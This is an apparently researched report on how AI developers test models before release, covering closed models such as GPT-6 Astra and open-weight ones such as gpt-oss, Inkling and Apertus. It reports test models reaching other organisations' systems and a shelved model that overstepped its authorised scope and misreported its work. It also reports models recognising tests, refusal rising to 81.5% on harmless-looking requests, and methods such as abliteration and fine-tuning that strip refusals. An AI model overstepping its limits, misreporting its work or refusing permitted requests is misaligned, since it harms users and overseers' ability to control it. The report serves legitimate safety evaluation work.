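Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from system cards, the long reports that labs publish when they release a model. Astra's card includes unwelcome findings, such as the decline in monitoring. OpenAI has also publicly corrected the card. On 9 September it added warnings about how much its behavioural tests could prove, and on 22 September it revised some health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. It keeps a fuller report on the safeguards private because some details would help attackers. That is reasonable, but it means the public cannot check all the evidence behind the decision to release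 the model.

A long model card can also be based on weak tests. Anthropic points out in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built.

### What still works without control of the weights

With enough money and staff, any developer could write a safety framework, test a model for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside testers and publish a system card. Filters, access limits, monitoring, user bans and withdrawing a model protect the public reliably only while the developer keeps the weights private. Any developer with the resources could also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but that training is less reliable once the weights are released.

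| Step | What the developer needs | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Expert advice and leaders willing to delay a release | It can guide the next release but cannot reverse this one |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Specialists, computing, unpublished test material and a secure place to run agents | The developer and anyone else can continue testing |
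| Outside testers | Willing experts and enough time before release | More people can test, though the results come too late to prevent release |
| Refusal training | Training examples, computing and red-teaming | Refusals remain in the weights, but others can train them away |
| Filters | Classifiers and staff to tune them | Users who run the model themselves can leave them out |
| Limited first access | A private service and a way to vet users | The limits end |
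| Monitoring and account bans | A service, its records and investigators | They work only on services that the developer runs |
| Withdrawal or repair | A team that can respond quickly | The developer can publish a corrected model, but old copies remain |
| System card | Staff time and candour | It remains just as useful |

### Where the labs have fallen short

The labs write their own frameworks, so they can also weaken them. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped its earlier pledge to pause. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter writer thezvi criticises a later change, made in version 3.3. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons had covered models that could significantly help attackers in general. After the change, it covered only models that could substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists.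 Anthropic called this a revision in the policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. Thezvi seems right that it weakened the policy, since the new threshold is harder to reach. Developers sometimes have good reason to change a threshold as they learn more about threats, but a commitment is fairly weak if the company can change the threshold as its models approach it.

Even a well-resourced lab can release a powerful model before government testers have been able to confirm that its safeguards work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the government's AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the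 final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. It released the model even though AISI had been unable to test that version properly, so the final safeguards may have worked, but AISI could not confirm it.

The incidents of 2026 are more serious, because they happened during the labs' own testing. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which is not in dispute, was one of several. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents in which test versions of their models reached other organisations' systems online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one involving an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI. It alleges that there were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that they resulted from a culture that put growth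 and speed ahead of safety.

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in. If so, its own experiments had weaker safeguards than its public products. Small developers face a similar risk, because testing a capable agent for dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous. A university that wants to do it needs a properly isolated network as well as good test questions.

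### Pauses, a shelved model and embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It later paused training of its most capable systems again, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

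In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Abandoning a release while competing closely with Anthropic was presumably expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that safety tests can affect a lab's decisions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. It had also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. The model was worse in some ways. OpenAI reports, in passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The model also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted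 its refusals, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The other main response was to give outsiders access. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations to take part. According to ITPro, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

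Some researchers think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

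The rules on publication are better, though far from ideal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules may make it difficult for employees to warn the public through Apollo, but they would also make it difficult for OpenAI to hide a bad result without anyone noticing. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days it had with Astra.

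## What tests does an open-weight release call for, and who runs them?

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-6 Astra not to refuse requests, and nobody outside the company should ever have access to it. With an open-weight model, outsiders can make such a version themselves, so a careful developer has to find out before release what that version could do. The developer also has to ask how much the release would add to what people can already do with other models.

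### Testing what others could make of the model

Testing a model only in its released form can reveal little about what it knows. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked the model long questions about each stage of creating a biological threat and graded the answers against a detailed rubric. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy not to refuse and gave it further training in biology, and the copy outperformed human experts, who scored about 20%. The zero accurately described gpt-oss as shipped, but it reflected the model's refusal training rather than its knowledge.

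*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests. It criticises earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests, because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first.

A worst-case test evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities after testers have removed its refusals. In a thorough test, they also train the model to perform the dangerous task as well as possible. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may do this to a released model without meaning any harm. Much of the relevant knowledge has ordinary uses, so a firm that fine-tunes a model to find security holes in its own network may also produce a better tool for breaking into other people's networks.

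Besides fine-tuning models, people merge them, cut parts out of them and compress them to run on cheaper machines. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that each of these other changes can weaken a model's safety. Testing every combination would cost too much, and researchers don't yet know which ones testers can safely skip.

Test results also depend on the attacker the testers have in mind, since a well-funded laboratory could do much more with the same model weights than a teenager with a laptop. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated. Zhang proposes recording these assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before seeing any results. The proposed profile covers an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation,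 infrastructure, money and time. Writing one would take a small developer little effort and would make results from different developers easier to compare.

Even a thorough worst-case test provides better evidence of danger than of safety. Testers who get a model past a dangerous threshold have shown that it can be done, but those who fail may have used the wrong method. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making a similar point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. The testers' failure is less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because they have a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as copies exist.

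### Measuring the danger behind the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to measure the difference between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally, they would ask both versions realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They instead multiply two separate measurements.

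The first is accuracy on a proxy test, a set of harmless questions that a model with dangerous knowledge should do well on. Theirs has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second is compliance, the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, which they measure with 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The product is the model's usable dangerous capability:

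usable dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the rise in that figure when someone removes the safeguards:

safety gap = usable capability without safeguards − usable capability as shipped

Suppose a model gets 60% of the proxy questions right and, as released, answers 10% of harmful requests. Its usable dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. If someone removes its refusals and it then answers 95% of harmful requests, that figure rises to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 without the model learning anything new. The safety gap is the difference, 0.57 − 0.06 = 0.51. If the attacker also trained the model until its accuracy reached 70%, its usable dangerous capability would be 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the gap would be 0.605.

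The safety gap measures how misleading a test of the shipped model would be, so a large gap does not mean that the developer was careless. Suppose another developer releases an equally knowledgeable model with no refusal training. It answers 95% of harmful requests from the start, so its usable capability is 0.57 both before and after any attempt to strip safeguards, and its safety gap is zero. Usable capability after that attempt is the better measure of the danger from a determined attacker, and it is 0.57 for both models.

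Testing only the shipped version can also reward superficial safeguards, which Casper and colleagues worry developers will add just to pass. In the invented example, superficial refusals would be enough to produce the reassuring result of 0.06.

The formula is fairly crude. It assumes a model is as accurate on requests for real help with an attack as it is on harmless multiple-choice questions, although the requests are much harder to answer well. A model that guesses at random among four choices will score about 0.25, so an ignorant model that never refuses would appear to have some dangerous capability. The numbers are more useful for comparing versions of a model, or models within a family, than for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

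Dombrowski and colleagues tested two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, at sizes from 500 million to 405 billion weights, and found that the gap grew with model size. This is what one would expect if larger models contain more knowledge and refusals hide most of it. It is mildly good news for community developers, whose models tend to be smaller, because skipping a test would probably leave less undetected. But this may not last, since Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach the High level in OpenAI's framework if progress continues at a similar pace.

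### Comparing a release with what people already have

Developers of open-weight models rely heavily on marginal risk when deciding whether to publish. This is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The estimate depends on the baseline, which could be a search engine and a textbook, the best open-weight model, or the best closed one. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because developers need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Using a closed model as the baseline can understate the added risk, because the closed model may well be more capable but has safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

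Small increases in dangerous capability can also add up, even when everyone agrees on the baseline and measures it carefully and honestly. Suppose the best downloadable model has a usable dangerous capability of 0.40. A developer releases one that scores 0.42 and truthfully reports that it adds only 0.02. That model becomes the new baseline, so the next developer can release a model at 0.44 and report the same increase. After ten such releases, the best downloadable model scores 0.60. The total increase of 0.20 might well have alarmed everyone if a single developer had proposed it.

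Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. One way is to set a ceiling in advance. If the ceiling were 0.50, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail, however little it added. The sixth developer would probably object that blocking its model achieves almost nothing, and would be right about that one model. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer set the ceiling.

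Once any developer publishes a model above the ceiling, attackers can use that model, and holding back the next one protects few people. A ceiling can therefore do much more good if the leading developers all observe it, including those in other countries. A university well behind the frontier can't enforce a ceiling by restraining itself, but it can at least avoid treating a less careful developer's latest release as proof that its own model is harmless.

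### gpt-oss: the most fully reported test

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best public example of how a developer can answer both questions. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training system, which few real attackers could match. They trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model for biology and another for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High level in that category.

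The researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3 for comparison. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate the most an attacker might get from it by jailbreaking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a score below o3's gave some reassurance. However, o3 may not have been far below that level, because OpenAI was by then treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

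The biology results were mixed. The human marks below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Human mark | gpt-oss after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above the mark |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two marks |
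| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (human average) | Above the mark |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below the mark |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the mark |

The altered model was good at answering questions but much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even after extra training on that task. This matters because someone trying to make a pathogen would presumably have many experiments fail. The model also could not process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

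The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly every test in the paper. The exception was the test of obscure practical knowledge, where accounts conflict. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead, OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the top scorer, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The difference is too small to matter, since the margin of error on some of these tests is several points. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that later tested Astra, helped run four more sets of questions. On these, the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

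The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored within three points of o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was too small to distinguish from chance. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The paper implies that hints helped, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model succeeded even with them.

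Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for this. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Web browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The model usually failed because it misjudged time limits, used its tools clumsily or abandoned good ideas too early, faults that have little to do with hacking. Better software around the model might correct them, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was fairly simple.

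Repeated attempts would help an attacker too. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone using a private machine to search public code for flaws could make that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not.

The comparison with other open-weight models changed during testing. When SecureBio did its work, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the altered gpt-oss was generally ahead of it. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both, found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could do with open-weight models. The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss had fallen because two other companies had published first. This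 closely resembles the invented example of the ten releases.

There is still good reason to believe the conclusion. OpenAI gave worst-case training to its own model but not to the competitors, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability, and that they might have got more capability out of the model with larger training datasets or by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity.

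Results like these go out of date quickly. Every model in OpenAI's 2025 comparison scored below the 36.4% mark on unpublished laboratory procedures, but Astra passed it comfortably thirteen months later. Astra is closed, but open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. The next company to test a leading open-weight model this way may well get a more worrying result.

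### Inkling: a broader test with fewer figures

Thinking Machines took a similar approach in 2026 with Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, and covered more kinds of harm. One set of internal tests examined weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and misbehaviour while using tools. A third paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless requests are useful because without them a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

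The four outside groups that tested Inkling each focused on different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable people, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, whose researchers built the safety gap toolkit, tried to get the model to reveal dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected it was being tested.

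The versions that Thinking Machines had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at those tasks, but Thinking Machines describes no such attempt with its own model. If it made none, its test shows the effect of removing the refusals, but not what capabilities a skilled attacker could add.

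Thinking Machines decided that releasing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk. It considered capability scores, but also whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This is a sensible addition to the usual idea of marginal risk, because an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that is much easier to use.

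However, Thinking Machines' account contains no scores, so readers can't check how close the comparisons were. The standard was also relative throughout. Outside testers either found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models or found safeguards no weaker than those of such models. If those safeguards are generally poor, matching them is not much of an achievement. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

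One change it proposes is staged release. Before publishing the weights, a developer could let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own machines, as they can through Thinking Machines' Tinker service. The developer could then see how people try to alter the model while it can still stop them. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, and without that, a staged release could become an ordinary release that takes longer.

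### How often developers report these tests

Few developers report anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten families of language models released in 2025. They ranked organisations by total Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025 and took each one's most popular 2025 model, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and gpt-oss.

| Safety measure | Families whose reports mention it |
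|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests on deliberately altered versions | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to make safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing copies and derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Even the six reports that mention training data vary widely. IBM's Granite 3.3 report gives the subject a whole section, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 give it three sentences at most. Some of the passages concern later safety training rather than the removal of dangerous material before pretraining. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mention choosing data for safety, and no report in this group mentions any of the other measures.

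Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" in these counts doesn't mean a measure was absent, and they did not judge how good the reported work was. A company might run a worst-case test and keep the results private, perhaps because the details would help attackers or because its lawyers advise against publishing them. The survey also leaves out some safety work, such as the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published for other people to run alongside a language model.

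Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta reported assessing whether Llama models could help with chemical and biological weapons but did not publish its methods or results. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the tests were, and other developers can't use the results as a baseline for their own releases.

The largest review is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, published by the research institute RAND. It covers 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The researchers argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose four standards for "proportional evaluation", labelled PE1 to PE4. One family met all four and most met none. RAND's public summary neither defines the standards nor names the family that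 met them all, so the count alone doesn't show how demanding they are or which ones developers usually miss.

Both reviews reach similar conclusions, but they are not entirely independent, since Stephen Casper is an author of each. They were also written at slightly different times. When Casper and colleagues wrote theirs, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Inkling's developer has since reported doing the same.

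The Casper survey is mostly evidence about companies, which produced nine of its ten language-model families. The exception, LLaDA, came from an academic group. Its report mentions none of the five measures, but neither do the reports for DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. One academic model is too few to support a judgement on universities, and the survey did not include Apertus, the Swiss public model, which had its own review before release. The survey does show that the usual practice of companies releasing open weights is not a very high standard for a community developer to match, though matching what OpenAI did for gpt-oss is much harder.

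### Who can do the testing

A university could do some of that work. Dombrowski and colleagues give away their toolkit, which can alter and test models of up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight high-end chips. A group able to train a large model can probably find such a machine for a few days. The group could then test its model with and without refusals, do the same to a well-known open-weight model, and publish the comparison. If its own model scored far lower, that would be decent evidence of low marginal risk.

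The other part of a worst-case test, training the model to be as dangerous as possible, is much harder to copy. The testers need a budget like the attacker's, specialists who can write realistic material, and people who know how to draw out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI had all of these, along with a closed model whose risks it had already assessed. The training also produces a model made to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which the testers have to keep from leaking. OpenAI did not publish its altered versions of gpt-oss. A university would need to consider how to store such a model and who could access it before starting.

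Outside experts can supply some of the missing skill, but they need time and information. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session with the authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

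The review improved the tests. OpenAI added training on laboratory errors, replaced an outdated virology test and added new questions that the model could not have seen online. At least one of its decisions to reject advice was not an attempt to make the model look safer. One suggestion was to drop an imperfect test of laboratory procedures from the safety thresholds, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. However, the company chose the reviewers, decided which advice to take and made the final decision to release the model.

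Independent researchers can keep testing an open-weight model after release without an invitation, but some developers make this legally risky. Casper and colleagues criticize some major open-weight developers for not consistently promising to leave good-faith safety testers alone, and even for creating legal or technical obstacles for them. Making this promise takes no resources, so a small developer could easily do better than a large one.

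Governments could test models before release on behalf of developers who lack the means. Britain's AISI already tests open-weight models, but people could already download some of the models in its published comparisons before the results appeared. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for AI models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Little about the programme is public, so these details may be wrong. If MacCarthy is right, the government offers this help only to developers who can still repair a model after release.

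## How do non-profit, public and volunteer projects handle safety?

Before releasing version 1.5 of Apertus in October 2026, its Swiss developers gave early copies to a federal laboratory for weapons hazards, a cyber research centre in the defence ministry and a private security company for testing. Community projects vary widely, though. The developers of Marin, another fully open model, say they did no safety testing.

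### Apertus: a review that can block a release

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead the Apertus project with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. One model has 8 billion weights and the other has 70 billion. The first versions, from September 2025, were trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and version 1.5 also accepts images and sound. The team publishes its code, its training recipe, a list of every dataset, and a charter of principles for how the models should behave. It removed personal information and toxic text from the training data, along with pages from websites that had opted out, including pages from older crawls.

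*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that outsiders can remove a released model's refusals, which also led OpenAI to alter gpt-oss before testing it. The paper warns against treating safety tests like performance tests, because a model that gives real help with a bomb isn't safe even if it is harmless in nine other ways, whereas a model can do badly on one maths test in ten and still be good at maths. Under the team's rules, a single harm that is both likely and severe can block a release.

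The team made a second copy of each candidate model and removed its refusals by "abliteration", which cancels the direction in the model's internal activity that refusals depend on. Reviewers then tested by hand whether either copy would help with weapons, disinformation or child abuse. With the unaltered copy, they played malicious users who claimed innocent motives over several conversations. They ran every test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian as an example of a language with less training data and a different alphabet. The people deciding on release then received the full results and a recommendation from the project's safety and security lead.

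The team gave outside testers access to the altered copies too. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, examined the models' weapons-related abilities. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a private company, examined the models' hacking abilities, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed their overall risks.

This is quite close to OpenAI's procedure. Xu and colleagues don't name the people who make the final decision on Apertus. They also don't describe any release that the review stopped, so outsiders have not yet seen its stated power to block used. Two of the three outside testers belong to the same federal government that runs the two universities, though they are probably still harder to pressure than a contractor who hopes for repeat business.

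### What the reviewers found

Without its refusals, Apertus produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons that kill indiscriminately. The reviewers judged that none contained enough information to build a weapon at home, or more than a person could find on the web. They assumed a moderately skilled attacker who works at home and learns by asking the model questions. They left out biological weapons, because making them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the components are so hard to obtain and assemble.

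Zhang recommends stating assumptions about the attacker, which here would show that the review did not cover what someone with access to a biology laboratory could do. That risk was a large part of OpenAI's concern with gpt-oss. Xu and colleagues consider tests of that risk important for frontier models but not a priority for a medium-sized one. They also describe no attempt to train the altered copies for dangerous tasks. Like Thinking Machines with Inkling, they seem to have done only the half of a worst-case test that takes fewer resources.

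Orange Cyberdefense found that the Apertus models had limited use for hacking and were well behind other common open-weight models. The Apertus models also did not produce output in a fixed format reliably enough for an attacker to automate them.

The reviewers based their child sexual abuse tests on published rulings of the Swiss Supreme Court, so that every request concerned unequivocally illegal conduct. Version 1.5 refused these requests much more often than version 1.0, and about as often as other open-weight models of its size. Without refusals, it was no more helpful than altered models that people could already download.

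The propaganda test is less convincing. The reviewers asked for social media posts and short articles in several less widely used languages, and free online detectors caught every one they received. But readers rarely run such posts through a detector, so text that a detector catches may still fool them.

The model had several problems in Serbian, the low-resource language of the five tested. It refused fewer requests about weapons than in the other four languages. In those four, it consistently warned that bad health advice was harmful and almost always rejected a false suggestion that a private person had faced a lawsuit, but it did neither reliably in Serbian. The team released the models anyway, partly because they did better on these tests than other open-weight models. This kind of relative standard lets risk increase gradually from one release to the next. The gaps in Serbian are also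 worrying for a project whose main strength is its range of languages, because five languages are a small sample.

Xu and colleagues say they ran out of time to include INTIMA, a test of how models behave as companions. They tried some manual tests on suicide and self-harm but did not report the results because they could not guarantee that the tests were valid. They did not test financial, legal or electoral advice.

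They also keep the criteria for the manual review private, because a list of what makes an answer useful to a weapon-maker would help weapon-makers. Anyone can request the full review report, but the public account doesn't give scores or the number of test prompts for the manual review, so most readers have to take its conclusions on trust. Although the project publishes nearly everything else, it has the same problem as the companies because it also has good reason to keep some safety details private.

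Ordinary faults were easier to share. A month before release, 15 organisations with about 50 engineers and experts tried out the models for everyday use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault in the 70-billion-parameter model, which sometimes kept writing after it requested an outside tool and invented the tool's answer. The team corrected the faulty setting before release. Howard would expect outsiders to find faults like this, and here they found it early enough for the fix to reach everyone.

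After release, people have to accept a use policy before they can download the weights from Hugging Face. This won't stop anyone willing to lie, but it lets the team tell the people who run the models about later corrections.

### What post-training gained and what it cost

The smaller Apertus model went through four stages of post-training. It learned first from example answers, then through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, then from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, the team trained it to follow the charter. Xu and colleagues measured the model after each stage.

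| 8-billion-weight model after | Charter alignment | ToxiGen | Refusals of harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 33.4 | 53.8 | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 73.3 | 7.6% |
| Pairs of answers | 56.8 | 81.9 | 79.0% |
| Charter training | 66.7 | 81.7 | 81.5% |

The charter score measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, with a correction for their length. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful and harmless statements about social groups, and a higher score is better. The last column comes from the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of mostly innocent requests that resemble harmful ones.

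Charter alignment doubled, but the model came to refuse four in five of the OR-Bench requests. The larger model's refusal rate also rose, from 2.9% to 67.6%. The benchmark consists of requests that are likely to confuse a cautious model, so these rates don't apply to everything people ask. Some of the requests also deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues trust the trend more than the exact rates. The trend is still bad, because a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist asking about poisons could easily be refused.

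Most of the ToxiGen improvement came from reinforcement learning, which barely increased refusals. Training on the pairs of answers then added 8.6 points on ToxiGen and 22.5 on the charter score, but raised refusals from 7.6% to 79.0%. This suggests that the model could have become much less toxic without refusing so often, though perhaps without following the charter as closely.

Both gains may overstate the improvement in safety, because the team trained the model on the charter and consulted ToxiGen while adjusting the later stages. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks that the team did not consult, is a fairer test. Attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on version 1.5 of the smaller model, down from 35.2% on version 1.0. The model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of jailbreaks written by people. Among the models Xu and colleagues tested for comparison,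 attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time on the smaller OLMo 3, 39.2% on Meta's Llama 3.3 and 1.6% on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Alibaba's result shows that a model of this size can resist known jailbreaks far better than Apertus does.

Refusals burden honest users who run the model as released, but not attackers who remove them. With Apertus, an attacker may not even need to alter the model, because the team publishes the version from every training stage, including the one that refused only 3.6% of the OR-Bench requests. A hospital that finds the final version refuses too often can also use an earlier one.

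### Why a high WMDP score is no sign of safety

Developers often list WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) among their safety results. This test uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A higher score means the model has more of this knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would share it.

Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the smaller Apertus model's WMDP score rose from 51.4% to 53.5% and the larger model's from 54.9% to 56.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to general improvement, since much of what WMDP covers is ordinary science. They did not try to lower the score, and in their main safety comparison they treat neither a higher nor a lower score as better. When they compare base models, however, they average WMDP with tests of bias, toxicity and cultural knowledge under the label "higher is better", so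 knowing more about weapons improves a model's average.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 3, uses yet another convention, rescaling all its safety scores, including WMDP, so that higher means safer. Someone who copied the WMDP figures from the two reports into one table could easily rank the models backwards.

Post-training can also hide a model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured a score of 63.7% for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 45.8% for the finished version. The finished model probably didn't lose that much knowledge. It may avoid such questions or answer them differently, and the two tests used slightly different formats. Attackers can undo much of post-training, so the base model's score is the better guide to what they could recover.

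### From EleutherAI and BLOOM to OLMo

Community developers were publishing large models before tests like WMDP existed. EleutherAI began as a volunteer group and released several language models from 2021 onwards, arguing that outside researchers needed access to large models to study their risks. BigScience followed in 2022 with BLOOM, whose main protection against misuse was its restrictive licence. EleutherAI has since turned to technical protections, including an experiment that filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

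*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on a newer fully open project, names BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia models as forerunners of OLMo, which Ai2 announced in 2023. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in late 2025 with its training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, according to *Olmo 3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the model's developers.

During training, Ai2 checked OLMo 3 against the safety tests it had used for earlier models. It then ran four tests it had kept separate, covering toxicity, social bias, jailbreaks and hazardous knowledge. Keeping some tests separate is good practice, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model against the same test may raise its score more than they improve its safety. Only the hazardous knowledge test, WMDP, concerns dangerous capabilities, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could help someone work out why an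 experiment failed.

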